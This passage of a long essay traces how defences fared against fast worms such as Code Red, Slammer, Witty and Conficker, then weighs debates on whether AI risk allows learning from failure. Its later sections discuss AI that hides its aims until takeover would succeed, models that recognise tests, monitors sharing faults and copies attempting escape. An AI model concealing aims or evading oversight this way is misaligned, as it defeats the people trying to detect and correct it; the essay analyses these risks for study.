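Melissa spread only when somebody opened a document, but the worms of the next few years spread without human action by exploiting vulnerabilities in software that accepted messages from anyone on the Internet. Three of these worms, Code Red, Slammer and Witty, appeared between 2001 and 2004, while Kurzweil was telling audiences that defences had kept pace. Researchers measured their spread in hours and even seconds, so we can check his claim against those times.

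### Code Red and slow patching

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*. A worm that used the flaw appeared on 12 July. Because of a mistake by its author, every copy generated the same list of "random" addresses to attack, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already tried. Two eEye programmers analysed the worm overnight and named it Code Red, after the soft drink they drank to stay awake.

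A version without the mistake began spreading on 19 July. Moore and colleagues observed it by monitoring a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of the Internet. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so the machines that did were probably infected. The researchers counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The worm stopped spreading at midnight, when its author had programmed it to start flooding the White House website with traffic. The research firm Computer Economics estimated that Code Red and a successor that used the same flaw cost $2.6 billion.

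By 19 July the patch had been available for 23 days. Moore and colleagues then measured how quickly people installed it by testing a random 10,000 of the infected machines every day from 24 July to 28 August. The number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and expert warnings that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August. The patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent only when the worm returned, and by then it had infected about 275,000 addresses in a day.

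Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, found a similar delay the next year among servers that used OpenSSL, a common encryption package. Its developers announced a serious flaw in July 2002 and published a fix. Two weeks later, more than two-thirds of the vulnerable servers he was tracking still lacked it, and many administrators acted only after a worm appeared in September.

Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the machines infected by Code Red were ordinary office computers, whose users did not know they were running a web server and so did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose sharply at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, although companies usually leave their web servers on overnight.

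eEye analysed Code Red in one night, which fits Kurzweil's claim of a response "within hours, or days", but most owners did not have the patch until weeks later.

### Slammer's arithmetic

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) called it the fastest computer worm in history.

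Slammer spread quickly because it was small enough to fit in a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. A machine infected with Code Red tried only about 11 a second, because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply.

The Internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. If those were nearly all the vulnerable ones, about one guess in 57,000 succeeded. At 4,000 guesses a second, an infected machine would have found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Each victim then started guessing too, so the total would have doubled roughly every ten seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red.

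If Slammer infections had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, the worm would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in about 140 seconds, or slightly more than sixteen doublings. The outbreak took longer because infections doubled that fast only during the first minute. After about three minutes, Slammer was sending 55 million packets a second and clogging the networks it used to spread. It still infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

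Administrators at many sites were blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which relieved the congestion. But Moore and colleagues found that the filters did nothing to limit the worm's spread, because the first ones went up long after it had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a port, or numbered channel, that few people needed for anything important. Blocking a worm that used the port for web pages might have done more harm than the worm.

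Kurzweil gave his "hours, or days" lecture two and a half years after Slammer. A response within hours was far too late to protect the machines vulnerable to that worm, and responding twice as fast would have saved almost none of them.

He was closer to the truth when he said in the same lecture that nobody had taken the Internet down for even a few seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that most of the backbone providers, which carry traffic between networks, appeared to remain stable, although there were several reports of disruption. Individual sites did much worse, because a single infected machine could fill a site's whole connection and cut off every other computer there. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and so did data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

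Slammer carried no code for damaging the machines it infected, so defenders can't take the credit for its doing no worse. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, pointed out in a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

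### How fast would a defence have to be?

Five months before Slammer, three of the researchers who later measured it predicted worms of this kind in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002). They modelled Code Red's spread mathematically, then worked out how an attacker could improve on the worm.

One improvement was a hit list of some vulnerable machines, which the attacker finds in advance. The worm starts on all of them, skipping the slow beginning of the outbreak. A worm that starts on 1,000 machines has in effect already completed ten doublings. The copies can also coordinate their searches, so they waste less time on addresses that other copies have tried. Staniford and colleagues called a worm that started from a hit list a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about 15 minutes of fame. A "flash worm" would carry a list covering the whole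 Internet and would hardly need to search.

"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" (2002) also warned of worms that spread slowly enough to escape notice, and argued that one of these could take over more than 10 million machines. It proposed an equivalent of the Center for Disease Control for the Internet, which was much more organised than the unregulated immune system that Kurzweil admired.

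In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) asked how well a containment system could work, whatever technology it used. They described such systems by how quickly they react, how they block the worm and how widely they are deployed. A system might block traffic from machines known to be infected, or any traffic that matches the worm's code. Either kind protects only the networks that use it.

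A simple calculation shows why reaction time is so demanding. Suppose an outbreak starts from one machine and doubles every T seconds. To stop it before it reaches n machines, defenders must act within

T × log₂ n seconds.

If defenders are willing to lose 1,000 machines, they have about six hours to respond to Code Red and 85 seconds to respond to Slammer. Because the worms spread exponentially, accepting more losses gains little time. Letting Slammer reach 10,000 machines would give defenders only another 28 seconds.

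A team of people might just have responded to Code Red in time, but Slammer spread too fast for any human response. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that defences against worms had to be automatic. IBM's immune system had automated much of the analysis, but to stop a worm like Slammer it would also have had to detect the outbreak and block it everywhere within a minute or so. Nobody would have had time to check that it was blocking the right traffic, so an automatic filter could cut off legitimate services, a milder version of the autoimmune damage that Joy had feared.

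### Witty and the worst case

The Witty worm attacked firewalls, which people install to keep intruders out. eEye had found a flaw in several products from Internet Security Systems, and the two companies announced it on 18 March 2004, together with corrected versions. Witty began to spread the next evening, Pacific time.

Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines and reached its peak in about 45 minutes. It infected 110 machines in the first ten seconds. So few machines on the Internet were vulnerable that it was practically impossible to find that many so quickly by guessing addresses at random. The worm's author must have used a prepared list of targets or started from machines he or she already controlled. The figure of 12,000 may be too low. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the antivirus company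 F-Secure's blog, noted that many infected machines broke down almost at once or sat behind other firewalls, so observers elsewhere might never have seen them.

Witty was the first widespread Internet worm to damage the machines it infected. Each copy sent 20,000 packets, overwrote a random part of the hard disk and repeated the cycle until the machine crashed or somebody restarted it. Half the infected machines had stopped sending packets within 12 hours. Shannon and Moore thought this was mainly because the worm had crashed them, although filtering and cleaning also contributed.

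| | Code Red | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outbreak | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 | 19 March 2004 |
| Time since the patch | 23 days | 6 months | 1 day |
| Machines infected | over 359,000 | at least 75,000 | about 12,000 |
| Time to infect most of them | under 14 hours | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Deliberate damage to the machine | defaced some web pages | none | overwrote parts of the disk |

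In all three cases, programmers had kept pace to the extent that they released a patch before the worm appeared, but too few machines had it installed. One could blame Code Red's victims for neglect, but it would be unfair to blame Witty's, who were running security software and had one day to update it. Shannon and Moore concluded that the patch model "has failed spectacularly". They wanted software makers to prevent vulnerabilities, and they wanted network defences that did not depend on every user being an expert.

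Weaver and Paxson tried to estimate how much damage a worm could do if competent people built it to cause harm. They imagined the worst plausible attack on the United States and roughly calculated its cost, so that society could judge how much to invest in preventing it (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). According to the newspaper Dawn, their main assumptions were that the attackers had state backing and knew of an unpublished vulnerability, and that the worm used it to enter through widely used Windows services and carried a highly destructive payload.

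Weaver and Paxson estimated the direct damage at $50 billion or more, about 19 times the figure for Code Red. Donelan (2004) gave the full range as $52 billion to $103 billion in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. He was sceptical, and pointed out that some people rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year anyway, so companies might already have budgeted for part of the cost. One precaution from the paper, reported by Information Security News, was to set a switch inside each computer to stop software from overwriting its start-up chip, as CIH had done in 1999. But Weaver and Paxson thought existing defences could not deal with a threat of this size.

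The estimate gives some support to Kurzweil's conclusion. Even the high figure is less than 1 percent of what the American economy produced in 2004, so the country would have recovered from the worst worm that Weaver and Paxson thought plausible. But they expected the defences to fail, so something else must have limited the damage in their estimate. Their result therefore fits Joy's explanation better than Kurzweil's.

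### Removing the conditions for an outbreak

In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features, and Windows programmers paused their work to look for flaws in existing code. Most editions of Windows Server 2003 did not install the web server by default, which dealt with one of the problems Code Red had exposed.

The change that affected most home users was Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a large free update released in August 2004. It switched on Windows XP's built-in firewall, which Microsoft had shipped switched off. The firewall rejected messages that the computer had not asked for, including those that carried worms like Slammer. Service Pack 2 also pressed users to turn on automatic updates, so that patches would install without users having to read about a flaw and find the fix.

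These measures work before anyone has noticed an attack. In Kephart and White's epidemic model, they lower the infection rate instead of raising the cure rate. Against a fast worm, this can greatly reduce the damage and give defenders much more time to react. If firewalls had hidden 90 percent of the machines vulnerable to Slammer, each guess would have been a tenth as likely to succeed, so the doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 85 seconds. Only 7,500 machines would have been left to infect, and by the same idealised calculation, the worm would have taken about 18 minutes to reach them all, instead of 140 seconds.

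Reducing the number of vulnerable machines would not have made the remaining ones safe. Moore and colleagues calculated from Slammer's speed that a similar worm could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, and the Witty worm later spread through a small population.

Some evidence suggests that prevention worked. When Microsoft patched another serious Windows flaw in October 2008, specialists regarded it as the first in several years that a worm could really exploit. Better software and firewalls are a likely reason for the gap, but attackers' aims were also changing. Shannon and Moore had already warned in 2004 about botnets, networks of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. A criminal who wants to send spam through a botnet or rent it out has good reason to avoid an outbreak that makes the news. Spectacular worms therefore probably declined partly because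 attackers moved to quieter crime.

Kurzweil's immune system mostly reacted to outbreaks rather than removing the conditions for them. Reaction had worked tolerably well against viruses on floppy disks but failed against worms that spread in minutes. The defences that helped most against these worms were already in place when the worms arrived.

Part of the analogy still holds. People kept their computers and made them safer as the danger grew, which is concurrent defence in a broad sense. But some of what Microsoft did was closer to the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil recommended for nanotechnology, because the company stopped giving everyone features that most people did not need and that attackers could use.

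The change also makes the analogy harder to extend to other technologies. Microsoft could alter the design of a very large share of the world's computers by shipping an update. The nearest equivalent in medicine is vaccinating people before an epidemic, which requires a vaccine against a germ that may not exist yet. Microsoft also had Code Red and Slammer to learn from. A firewall protects against many worms that nobody has written yet, but Microsoft switched it on for everyone only after several expensive outbreaks.

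### What defenders achieved against Conficker

Conficker tested the new arrangements. Microsoft patched the flaw the worm used on 23 October 2008, outside its normal monthly schedule, because attackers were already exploiting it. The worm appeared on 21 November. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, and many people with pirated copies of Windows did not install updates. Later versions of the worm also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, so they could infect machines that the original would have missed.

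Estimates of Conficker's spread vary widely. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) gives a range of five million to 13 million infected machines one year after the worm appeared. An F-Secure employee estimated 15 million at the peak, which others thought too high. All these figures are far above Code Red's, even though more people had firewalls and automatic updates by then.

Conficker's unknown author wanted to control the infected machines, so each one generated a list of 250 Internet domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The author needed to register only one of those names to send the machines new code. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, and a group of software companies, academics and domain registries, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, began registering or blocking them before the author could use them.

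The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and other top-level domains. The group had less than three weeks to organise registries around the world, and it blocked most of the names. But nearly a million machines had already received the new version, and they could also pass updates directly to one another without using a domain name. In April 2009 some of these machines installed a program for sending spam and another for frightening people into paying for fake antivirus software.

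The Rendon Group wrote its account for the US Department of Homeland Security from interviews with 15 of the group's members, who also reviewed the draft. It is therefore largely the group's assessment of itself, though several members insisted on including the failures. Nearly all of them believed they had achieved their main aim of stopping the worm's author from using the whole botnet for a major attack. This is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody knows what the author intended. Some researchers suspected that the publicity had scared the author off, and others suspected that the author had never tried very hard.

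The members were much harsher about the effort to clean up infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure". Millions remained infected, so the group had to keep blocking domain names for as long as the worm's author might return. Criminals had already regained control of an earlier botnet, Srizbi, after about two weeks because the security firm FireEye could not afford to keep registering the domain names the infected machines used.

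The group had time to organise because Conficker's author was keeping the infected machines for later use and needed a way to send them instructions. If the worm had carried Witty's payload, it could have started destroying data on each machine as soon as it arrived, and blocking domain names would not have prevented the loss.

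## 2002–2025: the objection that one failure may be final

People built most defences against viruses and worms, including CERT, only after an attack had succeeded. An irreversible failure would leave nobody to learn in this way. Joy feared this in 2000, and later writers built on his fear by arguing that success against repairable dangers is weak evidence of future success against a danger where the first serious failure is also the last.

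### Dangers that rule out trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, because it would end intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. By this classification, Slammer was global but endurable, since people could recover by restarting and patching their computers.

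Bostrom argued that people had developed habits and institutions for managing endurable dangers, from poisonous foods to influenza, through long trial and error. He considered this reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", useless against existential risks because nobody gets a second attempt. People would have to foresee such a disaster and pay to prevent it without having seen an example.

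He expected them to find this hard. Nobody has witnessed a disaster of this kind, so people's fear is probably out of proportion to the threat. Protection is also a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so markets tend to supply too little of it. Both points count against Kurzweil's claim that greater danger brings a greater response.

Bostrom also doubted that defences would be ready in time. He thought a destructive self-copying nanomachine would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide shield against it, so the weapon would probably exist for a time before the shield did. As a biological example, he cited Australian researchers who accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

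Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thought people had avoided one so far through luck rather than wise policy. Nuclear weapons, for example, require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one, governments could not have kept the bomb away from everyone willing to use it. Joy had likewise attributed the mildness of computer viruses to the nature of the technology rather than the skill of the defenders.

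The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments have become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Bostrom left open whether this is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. A disaster at that threshold would leave billions of survivors, who could learn from it if enough of their institutions still worked.

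He wanted people to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which is close to the case for defence that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made in 2023. But he thought this would not be enough when protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

### The first critical try

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that people wrongly believe they understand AI. He noted that there were no empirical data from which to calculate the risk, and that people's biases grow worse under pressure and uncertainty. The early virus debate was easier to settle because Kephart and White could refute Tippett's forecast by counting infections. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because there are no past cases to count.

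Yudkowsky put the objection most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. He argued that developers would have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI act as its makers intend, on the "first critical try". He meant the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. They could learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they could not correct their methods after a mistake that killed them.

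Yudkowsky thought people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries to work out which ideas were sound. He expected them to have neither, because about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. He set a low standard for success, and would accept an AI that could carry out a decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

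In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in a critical reply, considered it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. Participants in an online discussion, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reprinted some of the book's main passages. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two periods, which they call Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried. Methods that researchers can test only Before have to work After.

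### The argument step by step

Applied to computer viruses, the objection has four steps.

1. Defences against viruses improved because people learned from attacks that succeeded.
2. This kind of learning requires survivors, and institutions that still work well enough to apply the lesson.
3. Some failures of AI would leave neither.
4. The virus record therefore does not show that the same method would work against those failures.

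The first step is largely true, although Cohen demonstrated viruses before they were a serious problem and IBM began to automate its defences before fast worms arrived.

The second step is easy to overlook because computer attacks have left so much intact. The programmers who stopped the Morris worm still had working computers, and the people fighting Conficker could call on domain registries around the world.

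Most of the dispute is about the third step, because it depends on what future AI can do and how it behaves. People on both sides sometimes overstate the conclusion, which is only that the virus record is not evidence that concurrent defence will work against a final failure. The argument does not show that such a defence would fail, or that a final failure is likely.

### How little a clean record proves

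Kurzweil made much of the fact that no virus had taken down the Internet. Suppose we count only attacks that would have put the whole network permanently out of use. There were none in the 38 years from the Morris worm in 1988 to 2026. If the risk is the same every year, at p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years without such an event is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 38, the chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when the yearly risk p is about 7.6 percent. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives 3/38, or 7.9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the clean record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 8 percent, which is an upper limit and not an estimate.

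| Yearly risk | Chance of 38 years without the event | Chance of 100 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% |
| 1% | 68% | 37% |
| 3% | 31% | 5% |
| 7.6% | 5% | less than 0.1% |

If the risk were 1 percent a year, we would probably still have the record we have, but the chance of getting through a century would be only 37 percent. We would need about 300 clean years to rule out that risk at the same level of confidence. The record is also weak evidence for telling a tolerable risk from an intolerable one. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should, after 38 clean years, favour the smaller risk by only about 59 to 41.

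Neither assumption is realistic. Far more depends on the Internet now than in 1988. Firewalls and automatic updates have presumably lowered the risk, but dependence on a few widely used programs may have raised it. The years are not independent either, because one outbreak leads people to prepare for the next.

A risk that changes from year to year could support either side of the argument. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, it adds up to less than 2 percent over all future time, so people who keep learning fast enough could survive indefinitely. If it doubles every year instead, the risk in the seventh year alone is 64 percent.

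The virus record also contains more evidence than a count of zero. The Internet's backbone held up during Slammer, and the country could have recovered from Weaver and Paxson's worst case, so a sensible estimate of the yearly risk to the network is probably well below 8 percent. But this evidence is about worms and computers, so applying it to AI requires a separate argument that AI failures would be limited in similar ways.

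A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when the danger is human extinction. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk* (2013) that our species is introducing "threats we have no track record of surviving", so its long survival gives no strong reason for confidence about them. Also, anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction in it, whether the risk was small or large. This problem does not affect the network calculation, because people would have survived the loss of the Internet and written about it.

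### Smaller failures may come first

The best reply is that people will learn most of what they need before the final attempt, even though that attempt allows no retry. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

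Christiano pointed out that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, and standards they could not yet meet for understanding an AI's internal workings. They could therefore make progress through ordinary research and development. He also expected AI to become capable enough to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. In his view, AI would help build defences against AI, much as programmers used computers to fight viruses.

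*AGI Ruin* states that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems, so the accusation of confusion is not quite fair to it. The two men disagree about how much of that information will still apply when it matters. Christiano thought nobody planned to apply an alignment method developed for weak systems to very strong ones in one leap. He expected developers to train continuously as intelligence gradually increased, which would let them correct their methods along the way.

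Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, took a similar position in the online discussion of the 2025 book. If things ended badly, he expected developers to have had "many shots and missed them all", rather than just one. He expected AI systems to take over the work of an intern, then a junior employee and eventually a manager, with misaligned ones causing harm at each stage. The damage would grow roughly exponentially, well before any AI could cause extinction. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their limits, could be warnings of this kind.

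Warnings help only if people act on them, and neither man was confident that they would. Barak said he did not expect success by default, and acknowledged that developers might explain their failures away. Christiano thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes at 50 percent, and COVID lowered his confidence.

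This makes their position much less comfortable than Kurzweil's, even though all three trusted in learning from experience. One reason to share their doubts is that people were slow to install the patch for Code Red.

### Would one failure be enough?

Christiano also objected to stories in which a single mistake kills everyone. He thought this would happen if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. In reality, he expected other capable AI systems to exist by then, which would either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. An AI attempting to take over would therefore face a world that other AI systems had already changed.

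A catastrophe that requires several things to go wrong can be very unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that five safeguards must all fail, and that each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, the total risk is slightly over 1 percent, about a thousand times higher.

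Whether safeguards are independent therefore matters more than how many there are. A company might use one copy of an AI model to monitor another, and both could have the same fault. Barak thought the large number of copies would help defenders, because if many tried to escape, some would probably be caught. This argument is good only if the copies make their mistakes separately rather than all reaching the same decision.

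Disaster may take many failures, as Barak supposed, but avoiding it may also require repeated success. One participant in the discussion pointed out that developers who have aligned one superintelligence must then align its more intelligent successor, and that their earlier success will not save them if they fail. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that ten in a row are safe is about 60 percent.

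### The nuclear example

Nuclear weapons are probably the best evidence that people can manage a danger without learning from the worst case. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, although the Cold War arsenals reached 70,000 warheads. Precautions taken in advance deserve some of the credit. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues did calculations to rule this out before they tested a bomb. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could strike back after a surprise attack, partly because they had put missiles on submarines, so each was less tempted to strike first.

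Bostrom also discussed this history and found it less reassuring. Formerly secret archives record a series of incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war. Scholars dispute how close it came and how much luck was involved. By the same calculation as before, the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first bomb in 1949 are compatible with a yearly risk of nuclear war between rival powers of up to about 3.8 percent.

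Nuclear scientists also made errors they could survive. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the yield reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thought it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere.

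The nuclear record shows that foresight can work, as do the space probes that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in their book. Engineers cannot retrieve a probe to repair it, but they sometimes get everything right on the first try. Yudkowsky and Soares attributed these successes to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they thought AI researchers lacked. The Castle Bravo designers had a good theory of nuclear reactions but still underestimated the bomb's yield by more than a factor of two.

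### Do lessons from weak systems carry over?

Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect smaller failures to teach the necessary lessons, because he thinks strong AI may fail in ways that weak AI does not. According to *AGI Ruin*, greater intelligence gives an AI new options, and a problem may appear only then, or return after a first patch has suppressed it. His example is deception. An AI might begin to hide its aims at some level of ability. If we guess that this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the remaining problems will first appear later, when the AI may already be deceiving its makers. The estimate of one-half rests on that guess, and he had no data for it.

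Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the other problems hardly matter, and if they solve it, they can then study the others. So the order in which problems appear does not greatly change the chance of success. His logic is right, but it means that success depends on solving deception in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated the difficulty by imagining someone deciding whether to make a man called Bob dictator of a country. This person first makes Bob mock dictator of his town to see whether he abuses his power. This is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him. Barak objected that in reality there would be many Bobs, each slightly more powerful than the last, and some would misbehave before anyone put one in charge of a country. He did not believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail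 completely after one more short training run.

This raises the old dispute about how fast AI will improve. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, traced most of the book's argument to writings from 2005 to 2008, in which an AI improves itself explosively fast. That scenario looks less plausible if progress is gradual. Defenders of the book replied in the discussion that gradual progress does not remove the gap, because there is still a point after which a takeover attempt would succeed. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* predicted gradual improvement until AI can do research by itself, then a jump. Lawfare's review of the book said that Yudkowsky and Soares had left questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system.

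Antivirus companies had learned from floppy-disk viruses that they had months to respond. This was no longer true by the time of Slammer, and nothing about the earlier viruses would have shown that. However, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had foreseen such worms by studying Code Red. Researchers could therefore learn the right lesson from a weaker attack, but the people running the vulnerable machines had not acted on it.

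### Accidents, misuse and an AI that waits

The strength of the objection differs between a large accident, deliberate misuse by people, and an AI that hides its aims until it can win. Writers on both sides often treat these as one kind of event, "an AI catastrophe".

Nobody intends the harm in a large accident, and nothing adapts to get around the response. Accidents also usually vary in size, so small ones reveal faults before a large one happens. The objection is weak for most accidents, including most AI failures in a power grid or a bank. It is strong when an experiment creates conditions that have never existed, as the first nuclear test did, because there may be no smaller version of the accident to learn from.

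Defenders against misuse often get some practice, since attackers differ in skill and many fail. Bostrom noted that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda had both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The objection becomes serious when one successful attack would be final, as it might be with an engineered germ that kills billions.

Kurzweil had counted on lethality to deter most attackers, but Bostrom had reason to doubt that deterrence would help much. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology. It might take thousands if each could kill a million people, or only one if that person could kill everybody. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to 10,000, a range of four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents the catastrophe only if the number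 needed lies between the old total and the new one. That interval is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving changes the outcome in about 7.5 percent of cases. Bostrom suggested that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 percent.

The objection is strongest for an AI that waits before doing harm. The Michelangelo virus also waited until a set date to do its damage, but researchers could take it apart, find the date and warn people. Nobody can yet read an AI's intentions from its program as reliably, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could choose when to act based on what its makers were doing.

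One participant in the discussion gave a simple model in which an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. The AI knows its chance and acts when it reaches 23 percent, so it behaves perfectly for 22 days. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it acts on day 18. They have then exposed it early, but at an 18 percent risk of losing control, and they still have to find out how to build an AI that would not try to take over.

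A safe AI and a patient hostile one would both behave well during those 22 days. The 38 years without a network-ending attack make a yearly risk far above 8 percent unlikely, but if an AI could hide its aims perfectly, 38 years of good behaviour would not rule out hostile aims.

There are good reasons to doubt that such an AI would get that far undetected. Christiano argued that training rewards impressive work, so an AI that hid its abilities would lose out to one that used them. This argument is persuasive about hidden abilities, but an AI could do excellent work and hide only its aims. Christiano accepted that, at some level of capability, AIs with many different motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence. Barak argued that an AI would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He expected any tendency to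 scheme to grow gradually from one model to the next, so researchers could observe it.

A participant who seems to have worked with Barak on research into scheming disagreed. This participant expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, because models would get better at recognising tests and companies would train them directly against whatever the tests had caught, and predicted that everyone would take the fall for progress. Another participant pointed out that researchers could study only the schemers they caught, which might differ in important ways from those they missed.

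The objection is strongest in its most speculative case, since an AI of this kind may never exist. Kurzweil made his own exception for a similar case, AI more capable than its defenders. If such systems do develop gradually, the best time to study them is while they are still bad at hiding, and researchers would have to do that work before any serious attack had shown it was necessary.

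## 2010–2025: billion-dollar losses and narrow escapes

A count of disasters that never happened leaves out what attacks have cost and how close some came to costing far more. Both became harder to ignore after 2010, because governments had begun to use self-copying programs as weapons. That year security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, showing that runaway software could harm more than computers and networks. In 2017 two worms released within seven weeks of each other caused billions of dollars of damage, and "nuisance" began to seem too mild a word for such programs.

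### WannaCry

Both worms used EternalBlue, a program the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written to exploit a flaw it had found in the way Windows computers share files. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that the NSA kept the flaw to itself for five years, so Microsoft had no chance to fix it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a tip-off. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which it had stolen.

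WannaCry appeared on Friday 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, and it used EternalBlue to copy itself between machines. It spread to about 10,000 computers an hour at its fastest, much slower than Slammer, but it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the attack's effect on England's National Health Service (NHS) for the British Parliament.

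WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run English hospitals and related services, and locked 34 of them out of some devices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported copies of Windows. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had sent out critical alerts in March and April. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None passed, but the agency had no power to make them improve.

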